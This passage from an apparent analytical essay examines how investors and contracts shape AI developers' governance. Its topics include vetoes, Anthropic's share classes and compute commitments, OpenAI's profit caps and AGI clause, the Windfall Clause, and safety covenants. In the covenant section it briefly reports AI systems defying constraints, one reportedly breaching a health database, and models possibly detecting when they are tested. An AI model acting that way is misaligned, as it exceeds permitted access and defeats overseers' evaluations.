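A veto can also fail because of its wording. Business Law Today describes a dispute between the venture firm Benchmark and Juniper, a company in which Benchmark held preferred stock with protective provisions, which gave it vetoes over certain changes. Juniper merged a subsidiary into itself and used the merger to rewrite its charter, turning Benchmark's shares into a junior series with weaker rights. Benchmark sued, but in 2002 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to stop the merger because the vetoes did not clearly cover changes made through a merger. Lawyers now commonly write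 vetoes that apply whether a company acts by amendment, merger or otherwise. A veto meant to protect a mission would need the same wording, and would probably also have to cover moving the developer's models into another company.

The NVCA form omits "blank check" preferred stock, which would let a board create new series with any rights it chose without asking shareholders, and which the form's drafters consider unusual in venture-backed companies. The omission makes it harder for a board to dilute an existing mission guardian's powers, but it also stops the board from creating a special share for a new guardian without shareholder approval. The form also offers a "pay-to-play" clause, which converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock into common if the investor does not put enough money into later rounds. An investor who bought preferred stock to get a safety veto might therefore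 have to keep investing to retain it.

Some rights give an investor influence without a vote. A board observer attends meetings and usually receives the directors' papers, so the observer can argue against a decision before the board makes it. Unlike a director, an observer normally owes the company no fiduciary duties. Microsoft took an observer's seat at OpenAI after the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and gave it up in July 2024.

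### Control that depends on results

The parties can also agree that control will change hands later. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked who should decide when a contract cannot settle every future choice. They imagined an entrepreneur with no money of her own, who cares about profit and about things that bring in no money, and a wealthy investor who cares only about profit. A founder with a mission is fairly similar to this entrepreneur.

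Suppose an investor is considering putting $90 million into a developer in return for all of its future cash. The work is equally likely to go well or badly. Somebody must then decide whether to keep the company independent or sell it, and the founder values independence at $50 million.

| | Cash if independent | Cash plus founder's benefit if independent | Cash if sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work goes well | $100 million | $150 million | $120 million |
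| Work goes badly | $10 million | $60 million | $90 million |

The founder and investor together do best if they stay independent when the work goes well and sell when it goes badly. An investor with full control would sell in both cases. The founder would want to pay him $20 million not to sell in the good case, but she has no money. A founder with full control would stay independent in the good case, but in the bad case she would agree to sell only if the investor gave her at least $50 million of the $90 million. He would then receive at most $70 million on average, so he would not invest.

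If the founder controls the company when things go well and the investor controls it when they go badly, the investor receives $100 million or $90 million, an average of $95 million. This makes the investment worthwhile, and whoever is in control makes the choice that is better for the two combined. Ordinary debt works similarly, since the borrower stays in charge while she pays and the lender gains power if she defaults. Aghion and Bolton's main result concerns the efficiency of this arrangement, but a later comment with the same title, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the result requires an additional condition. In a related model, Yerramilli (2011) finds that it is always best either to give the investor control in all cases or to let the manager keep control only after good performance.

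Like the valuation formula, these models leave out harm to the public, even if a sale would put a dangerous model into careless hands.

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) compared such theories with real contracts. Fourteen venture capital firms gave them the documents for 213 investments made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. On average, the investors had a claim to about half of the companies' value and the founders about 30 percent. Investors controlled the board in 25 percent of the rounds and founders in 14 percent. In the remaining 61 percent, neither side controlled it, typically because some seats went to outsiders whom both sides had to approve.

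Many of the contracts moved control as the theory suggests. Investors had a majority of the votes in 53 percent of rounds if the company met all its targets, and in 69 percent if it missed them. In one case, investors would take voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed figure. If the company did very well, investors lost most of their special powers. In 95 percent of rounds, their shares converted automatically when the company went public on good enough terms, usually a share price of at least about three times what they had paid.

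A mission-minded developer that succeeds under such a contract gains more freedom from investors. But a long safety pause that cuts revenue could trigger the same transfer of control as a failed product, since a test based on earnings counts any fall, whatever the cause. The parties could choose a non-financial test instead. In nearly 9 percent of the rounds, some right or payment depended on non-financial performance, and in about 4 percent this included voting rights. A contract could similarly shift votes to a mission guardian after a failed safety evaluation, as long as the parties agreed on who would judge the result.

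The study is a better guide to the range of possible terms than to what a large developer will accept. The median round was $4.5 million, and the venture firms, which already had relationships with the researchers, were probably better than average. Still, 38.5 percent of the rounds went to companies without revenue, so investors demand control even when a company has no sales to protect.

### Investors who do not steer

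Investors may have strong rights on paper but seldom use them. Dessein's *Information and Control* argues that the less an investor knows about a venture at the start, the more formal control it gets, but the less it interferes. A founder who shares the investor's aims risks little by handing over control, and doing so helps persuade the investor that it will not need to use that control.

In other cases, investors obtained little control or obtained it too late. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, raised nearly $2 billion from well-known funds, none of which had a seat on its main board, and it collapsed in 2022 after misusing its customers' money. SoftBank invested billions of dollars in the office company WeWork while the founder, Adam Neumann, controlled it through shares with extra votes. After WeWork failed to go public in 2019, SoftBank had to buy Neumann's consent, like the investor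 in the example above. It agreed to a package for him worth up to $1.7 billion as part of a rescue in which he gave up control.

These cases show that a large investment does not guarantee influence. This weakens the common argument that investors will inevitably force a developer to hurry, but it also means nobody can count on investors to restrain a reckless one. Because the cases are famous for going badly, they don't show how often investors quietly succeed in changing a company's plans.

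### Large stakes with few votes

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, have almost no votes. After the company's public offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Their shares are all Class N, which has no vote on ordinary matters. The shares become voting Class A shares only when Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer (Infobae, *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic*, 2026). All the Class A shares together carry only 49.9 percent of the general vote, and the founders' single Class F share carries the rest (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

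Lichtenberg reports that converting all its remaining notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6 percent, but Amazon can convert only while it holds no more than 12 percent, a cap that it "elected not to waive". Google's cap is 14.99 percent. Amazon's 14.6 percent stake seems to exceed its own cap, and neither Lichtenberg nor Infobae explains why. The cap may use a larger share count, like the one behind Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, by which Amazon holds about 10.7 percent. If only Amazon can waive the cap, it probably exists for Amazon's benefit, perhaps to avoid problems with accounting or competition rules, and gives Anthropic little protection from a larger stake.

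Class N shares do have one power under Delaware law, which gives any class of shares, even a nonvoting one, a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm its special rights. Amazon and Google together own 65.5 percent of Class N, enough to defeat such an amendment. The Delaware Supreme Court interpreted this right narrowly in 2024, when it ruled that nonvoting shareholders of Snap and Fox had no separate vote on amendments that reduced officers' legal liability, because the change did not affect any special right of their class.

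Microsoft similarly does not appoint OpenAI's directors, despite its large stake. jeanne-s puts that stake at 27 percent in March 2026, against 26 percent for OpenAI's foundation, which appoints the directors, and 11 percent for SoftBank. These investors have still had influence. SoftBank, for example, needed no vote to press OpenAI to remove its profit caps, because it made part of a $30 billion investment depend on their removal. When a developer needs more money from an investor, the investor can bargain for changes that its existing shares do not entitle it to demand.

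Founder control is more extreme at SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in 2026. Before the merger, SpaceX reported to the Federal Communications Commission that Musk held about 42 percent of its equity and 79 percent of its votes. His current holding may differ, because those figures predate both the merger and SpaceX's public offering in June 2026. A founder with such a large majority can change almost anything that depends only on the general shareholder vote. Any safety promise would then depend on him, unless someone else held a veto or an enforceable contract.

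### What two regulators learned about the cloud partnerships

Two competition authorities obtained confidential documents about these relationships. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published a report a year later but often did not name the company that had agreed to a particular term.

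The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity, some rights to share in the developers' revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large portion of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. Each side also gave the other access to resources and information, which could include sensitive technical details. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, but did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

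The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic counted as mergers under British law. The lowest level of control that can count is "material influence" over a company's policy, which does not require a majority of votes. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained actual control, so there was no new merger to investigate. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It had closed the Amazon inquiry in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal thresholds, without deciding whether Amazon had material influence.

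The Microsoft decision is the best official evidence that a partner can influence a developer without choosing its board. The findings about Anthropic are less useful today because they predate its largest supply contracts, which date from 2026. According to Lichtenberg, Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

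### Power over computers and customers

A developer cannot train or sell a model without computers, so a supplier that can refuse or delay them has power over the developer that does not depend on owning shares. An exclusivity clause increases this power by preventing the developer from buying elsewhere. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. Microsoft gave up that right in the restructuring of October 2025, which left OpenAI freer to choose additional suppliers, but OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

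Anthropic's arrangements were looser from early on. NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round* reported in March 2025 that Amazon was Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner" but had no seat on its board. Anthropic now buys from several suppliers and can run its models on different kinds of chips. One newer supplier is SpaceX, whose xAI business competes with Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, relaying a Fortune report, puts the SpaceX agreements at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Having more suppliers makes each less able to dictate terms, but does not reduce the total Anthropic owes.

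The cloud companies also bring in customers. Lichtenberg reports that about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the companies running these marketplaces can see its prices and commercial terms, and that they may give priority to their own computing needs. All of these companies sell AI models that compete with Claude. A shareholder could therefore greatly help or hinder Anthropic even if its shares carry no votes.

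### Whether Anthropic could afford to slow down

Many of Anthropic's supply contracts require it to pay for computing capacity even if it leaves that capacity idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data center would delay them.

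These minimums are part of the $895.4 billion in purchases and leases that Anthropic disclosed on November 2. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, including $70.7 billion due within twelve months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of the earlier total, $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or so, about 76 percent, has no such conditions or rights. Reuters had reported a similar proportion for an earlier $518 billion total, with about 80 percent non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

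How much this discourages a slowdown depends on what Anthropic slows. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says its customers want more capacity than it has, so if it stopped training a risky model, it could use some of those computers to serve customers and might earn more for a while. Holding back a finished model is commercially riskier, because customers could move to a rival. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic's own commitments run for years.

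Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion, before fees, in November. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate until the end of 2030, it would add $288 billion, for a total of about $527 billion. Paying the $451.6 billion of commitments would leave $76 billion. Partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's figures, and at that rate would take another $55 billion. By this rough calculation, $21 billion, or about $5 billion a year, would remain for salaries, interest, taxes and everything else.

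Anthropic could probably afford a year without growth, since its cash is more than three times the payments due in the next twelve months. Four years without growth would leave it very little financial margin, and a lasting fall in revenue would force it to raise money, resell capacity or renegotiate. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it assumes that every conditional commitment goes ahead, but it is also too optimistic because it assumes that Anthropic needs no computing beyond what it has already ordered.

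One contract makes low revenue even more expensive. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, reports that Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chipmaker Broadcom to cover lease payments. The notes normally pay 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and the notes may convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price. On the full $42 billion, that would mean almost $1.7 billion more interest a year, or a conversion into shares worth about $49 billion. Like the earnings test in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, a revenue condition normally applies in the same way whether a company falls short because it is being careful or because it is failing.

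Anthropic's suppliers could still agree to wait for payment. Amazon and Google held Anthropic shares worth about $308 billion at the offer price, more than the $231 billion Anthropic must pay them over the next decade, so they would lose more from its collapse than from postponing some bills. But they also compete with Anthropic, so they might benefit if it fell behind, and they could ask for something in return for waiting. Lenders that own no Anthropic shares would have less reason to wait.

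## Caps on investors' returns and clauses triggered by AGI

Microsoft has both invested in OpenAI and supplied it, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. For six years, Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI capped its return on that investment. They also gave Microsoft no right to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most human work. Both terms were meant for a future in which OpenAI became so valuable that ordinary investment terms would give a few shareholders too much. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 and the AGI clause in April 2026.

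### The 2019 partnership

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in March 2019 created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computers and staff. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower.

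The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about paying investors.

Investors and employees signed paperwork, headed by a warning in a large purple box, agreeing that OpenAI's duty to its published Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The version for OpenAI Global, LLC, the partnership's successor, advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since money might not mean much after AGI. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company in OpenAI's structure, also allowed OpenAI to put all of its cash flow back into research without owing its members anything. Investors' returns were therefore capped, but they had no guaranteed minimum and no payment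 deadline.

According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, any profits OpenAI distributed would go first to the earliest investors and employees, then to Microsoft, and finally to the nonprofit. Li (2025) describes a late phase in which Microsoft would take 49 percent of profits until it reached its cap, after which OpenAI would keep everything.

### When a cap takes effect

Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 10 percent of a developer, with a cap of 100 times the investment, and no later round dilutes the stake. The investor receives whichever is smaller:

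share of the company × company value, or cap multiple × sum invested

| Company value | Value of 10% | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion | nothing |
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion |

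A 100-fold cap agreed at a post-money valuation of $10 billion takes effect when the company is worth $1 trillion. If later funding rounds halved the investor's stake, the company would have to be worth $2 trillion. The multiple alone is therefore a poor measure of how strict a cap is. A sevenfold cap agreed at a valuation of $100 billion takes effect at $700 billion, a lower threshold than that of the 100-fold cap.

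A cap can also make an investor more cautious about the company's risks, but only when the investor's stake is worth close to the cap. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and is considering a hasty release that is equally likely to double its value or cut it to $200 billion. An investor with an uncapped 10 percent stake would favor the release, because the stake's average value would rise from $100 billion to $110 billion. An investor with the same stake but returns capped at $100 billion would oppose it, because the average would fall to $60 billion. If the developer were worth only $200 billion and faced the same proportional risk, both investors would favor the release, because even a doubled stake would be worth only $40 billion, well below the cap.

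The nonprofit has the opposite financial interest. At $1 trillion it receives nothing from this stake, while the hasty release gives it an even chance of $100 billion. An organization that is meant to protect the mission but also receives the returns above investors' caps has a financial reason to gamble, so its duty to the mission has to outweigh that reason.

### How OpenAI loosened and removed its caps

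Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, as Quartz (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about an internal memo from January 2023 that projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could as easily have been zero.

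Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits would end once OpenAI had paid it the $92 billion, but from 2025 the unpaid amount would grow by 20 percent a year. Four increases would take the full $92 billion to about $191 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to meet the targets of all its investors, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. That total included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued its intellectual property. The nonprofit would also get whatever was left after OpenAI had paid every target, for instance after a public offering. The yearly increases loosened the caps the longer OpenAI took to pay, and Schizer objected that they would come out of the nonprofit's remainder.

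New investors wanted OpenAI to remove the caps. Journalists reported that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in October 2024 would turn into debt if the company did not restructure as a more conventional for-profit within two years. SoftBank attached a similar condition in 2025. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion if it did not convert by the end of that year.

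OpenAI's earlier investors had agreed that the mission came before their returns, which gave them little basis for demanding a change. The new investors had not yet signed anything and could make the restructuring a condition of their investment. Investors could use such a condition to secure a safety test, but here they used it to remove a mission commitment. It is hard to tell how much the conditions mattered, because OpenAI's leaders also favored the restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation, testified that the new structure could attract a broader range of investors and so made the mission more likely to succeed.

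Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that all holders exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares with no upper limit in the recapitalization of October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion. This already exceeded both its original $92 billion target and the $110 billion that the target would reach after one 20 percent increase. OpenAI thus removed the cap at about the point where the cap might have begun to limit Microsoft's returns.

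Whether the exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to $272 billion, close to Schizer's total. He also quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's work on the possible value of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. The table compares the value of a 26 percent stake with what the nonprofit would have had left after paying targets of $275 billion, or of $570 billion if the targets had all risen 20 percent a year for four years.

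| Value of OpenAI | Left after $275 billion | Left after $570 billion | 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | nothing | nothing | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $225 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $430 billion | $260 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $30.3 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if it does extraordinarily well, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. With the higher targets, the old terms are better for the nonprofit above a valuation of about $770 billion. OpenAI had passed that level by May 2026, when Luciano-Adams reported a valuation of $852 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the old terms' value to the nonprofit, because people who invested after 2023 would also have had claims, and OpenAI might have raised less money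 if it had kept the caps.

The foundation also received a warrant, a right to get more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation gets these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the higher the price is above that level. If the total number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but does not give an amount, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the old claim the warrant replaces.

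### The AGI clause

The caps limited Microsoft's returns from OpenAI, and the AGI clause limited which OpenAI technology it could use. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Their contract, made public at Musk's trial, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover the AGI system.

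The clause would have kept the most powerful technology from an investor and let the nonprofit decide how to use it. But applying the definition required judging which work is economically valuable and whether a system outperforms humans at most of it, and people could disagree about both for years. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI stood to regain control of its technology by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft had reason to slow the process down.

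Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the later changes. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This tied the clause to the caps, since Microsoft would lose access only once OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay those investors in full.

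An earnings threshold is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, though someone would still have to judge what a system was able to earn. But earnings are a poor measure of danger. A system that could help design a weapon might earn very little, while an excellent advertising system might reach the threshold without posing much risk.

The October 2025 agreement kept the clause but reduced what Microsoft would lose under it. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, but did not say who would choose the panel. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not define. At AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods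 would end at AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. These methods did not include the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so Microsoft could keep the models.

Accounts differ on when Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI technology. Luciano-Adams reports that Musk's lawyer dated them to the 2023 agreement, but Piedmont Exedra (2026), also reporting on the trial, dates them to the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's announcement supports the later date because it lists these rights among the terms that had changed.

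On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license through 2032 would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Willison, The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Microsoft's announcement does not mention the expert panel.

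The announced terms depend on dates instead of a judgment about AGI, which removes a likely source of disputes. It also means Microsoft no longer loses anything if OpenAI reaches AGI. The limit on revenue payments, which GeekWire reports as $38 billion, resembles the old profit cap but serves a different purpose. Money that OpenAI does not pay to Microsoft stays in the company, where it benefits all shareholders, including Microsoft, in proportion to their shares.

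### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI's caps depended on what each investor had negotiated. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a promise by the company itself to donate part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. The company would sign a contract with a "distributor", an organization that would spend the money for the public good. Each year's donation would follow a scale like that of an income tax, based on gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year:

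- nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of GWP
- 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of GWP
- 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of GWP
- 50 percent of profits above 10 percent of GWP

A company whose profits equal 2 percent of GWP would donate 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.209 percent of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues also give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume GWP will be $268 trillion. That company would owe about $488 billion for the year.

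The obvious legal objection is that directors may not give away shareholders' money on that scale. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors make it. If the company has a 1 percent chance of earning such profits from 2060 onward, they calculate that promising $488 billion a year forever costs about $649 million today. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million in that one year. (They subtract 10 percent for each year of waiting. Dividing by 1.10 for each year, as in the valuation formula used earlier, gives about $1.1 billion.)

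O'Keefe and colleagues draw a comparison with stock options. Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. The payment looks absurd for such a small company only in hindsight, because nobody knew in 2005 that Facebook would succeed. Delaware courts require corporate gifts to be reasonable, and they use the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. But O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern American case in which a court struck down a company's donation. They add that directors can point to benefits in return, such as better relations with employees and governments.

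This reasoning is persuasive when a company has a remote chance of a windfall, but it weakens as the chance rises. The promise's expected cost is ten times as high at a 10 percent chance as at a 1 percent chance. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies will be less willing to sign once they can foresee such profits, and they call the project time-sensitive. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to sign at that stage, because they may also weigh the public's interests.

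The thresholds are also so high that a developer could become one of the most profitable companies in the world and donate almost nothing. World output is now more than $110 trillion a year, so the 20 percent rate would start at over $1.1 trillion of annual profit. Rolfes calculated that Anthropic would need at most $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, which would barely reach the 1 percent bracket, if at all.

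O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways a company might avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, which the contract could prevent by counting the whole group's profits together. It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. They were more worried that investors would prefer competitors that had not signed. They suggested giving the distributor shares instead of cash and letting the company sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim to the windfall. That would make it easier to raise money, but if the company sold enough of these shares, little might remain for the public. OpenAI's nonprofit had a similar problem when investors' targets began to grow by 20 percent a year.

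One proposed variant would give a nonprofit bonds that convert into shares only if the company earns windfall profits. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is similar, but it depends on the share price rather than profits, and the foundation already owns a quarter of OpenAI.

### Investors who also sell computing

A cap limits what an investor earns on its stake, but not what it earns as a supplier. According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella testified that Microsoft earned money from OpenAI through payments for its Azure cloud service, a share of profits and its equity. It also gained technical knowledge and the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI. At a 20% profit margin, Microsoft would earn $50 billion from OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Similarly, Amazon agreed in 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on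 Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft.

So a supplier that has reached its cap still has reason to want the developer to grow quickly, and to charge it more. Under a cap like the one OpenAI used, an extra $1 billion of profit would go to the nonprofit, but an extra $1 billion in computing charges would go to the supplier. The 2019 rule that directors with stakes could not vote on conflicts offered some protection against overcharging, if the other directors could tell whether a price was fair.

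These objections show that a cap is a weak restraint on how investors behave. They are less damaging to its other purpose, deciding who benefits if a developer becomes extraordinarily valuable. A supplier has to spend money on chips, buildings and electricity to earn its fees, while a share can rise in value without the shareholder doing anything. If OpenAI were ever worth $30.9 trillion, the $250 billion Azure contract would equal 0.8 percent of that value, and Microsoft's 27 percent stake would be worth $8.3 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft's return on its investment would have been less than 1 percent of OpenAI's value.

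The $30.9 trillion valuation is highly speculative, but even a small chance of it matters. At that valuation, the nonprofit's ordinary shares would be worth about $22.6 trillion less than its old claim on the remainder. A 1 percent chance of that outcome is an expected loss of $226 billion, before discounting for time or counting the value of the warrant. That is more than the nonprofit's entire stake was worth when it gave up the old claim, which was $130 billion.

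## Safety promises written as contract terms

A profit cap changes what an investor can earn but leaves the developer free to release anything it likes. An investor who worries about dangerous releases can ask for a promise about the releases themselves. Suppose a developer and its lead investor sign a side letter with this covenant:

> The company will not release a model above the stated risk level without an independent evaluator's approval.

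This promise is narrow enough to avoid Tallarita's objection to contracts meant to govern everything, though a lawyer for either side would still want to rewrite most of it.

### The covenant, part by part

A covenant that covers only the "release" of a model may be too narrow. A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, and can argue that it has released nothing. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, mention several incidents in which experimental AI systems defied constraints, including one in which an OpenAI model reportedly breached Australia's health-system database. A ban on releases might not apply to a system still being tested. The parties could extend the covenant to internal use, but the developer would then need approval for part of its daily research.

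The "stated risk level" is harder to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one such level as AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Experts could disagree about what "significantly" means. The contract could instead name a test and a score, which anyone can check, but the score may be a poor guide to the danger. Wang and Soni report Anthropic's warning that models may detect when they are being tested, and that some abilities may be discovered only after release. If the contract requires approval only above the threshold, a model would not need approval if the test missed its dangerous ability. A safer draft would require the evaluator's approval for every model more capable than the last, unless the evaluator finds that the model is below the threshold.

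Somebody has to choose and pay the evaluator, and a developer that can replace its evaluator at will can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's policy sensibly requires that organizations reviewing its risk reports have no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the people doing the work have no close personal ties there. But these reviewers only publish comments. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by a venture fund, argues that a mission guardian needs a right to block decisions, because a board can consult the guardian and then proceed anyway.

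Gad Weiss, a legal scholar writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), points out that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than founders but also know less about the product, so they may miss a danger. The covenant should also set out what happens if the evaluator closes down or does not answer. Treating silence as approval lets the developer gain by submitting a complicated model at the last minute, while treating it as refusal lets one slow evaluator hold up the whole business.

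The evaluator needs the model, a version with the safeguards switched off, records of earlier incidents, and time. Anthropic's reviewers get a nearly complete copy of its risk report and some answers to their questions, so they still depend largely on tests that Anthropic chose. Time may be the scarcest of these needs. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that new models could arrive too quickly for the company itself to evaluate and safeguard them.

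The investor needs much less information than the evaluator, and a certificate is enough. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, sell models that compete with Anthropic's, and nobody benefits if detailed results about weapons circulate among shareholders.

Developers will ask for exceptions, especially for competition. OpenAI's safety framework, as Variant quotes it, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for this is that holding back a model achieves little if customers can already buy a comparable one elsewhere. But a developer has the most to lose by waiting when a rival has just released a system, so the exception can cancel the promise just when it starts to matter. The parties could let the evaluator decide whether the rival's system is comparable.

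The remedy has to work before the release, because no later payment can undo the theft of a model or the publication of its weights. The covenant could therefore require the developer to send the investor the certificate ten working days before any release, which leaves time to seek a court order.

Finally, the covenant can be changed. A board can change a company's own policy by itself, but changing a side letter ordinarily takes the investor's consent, which the investor may give too readily. Variant says instead that a board can alter a side letter by itself, and for that reason recommends putting such terms in the charter. Charters are not automatically safer, however. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 public benefit corporations traded on American markets, which found that only four required more than an ordinary vote to weaken the mission. Of the other 15, 13 required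 more than an ordinary vote to change other parts of the charter.

### Events nobody foresaw

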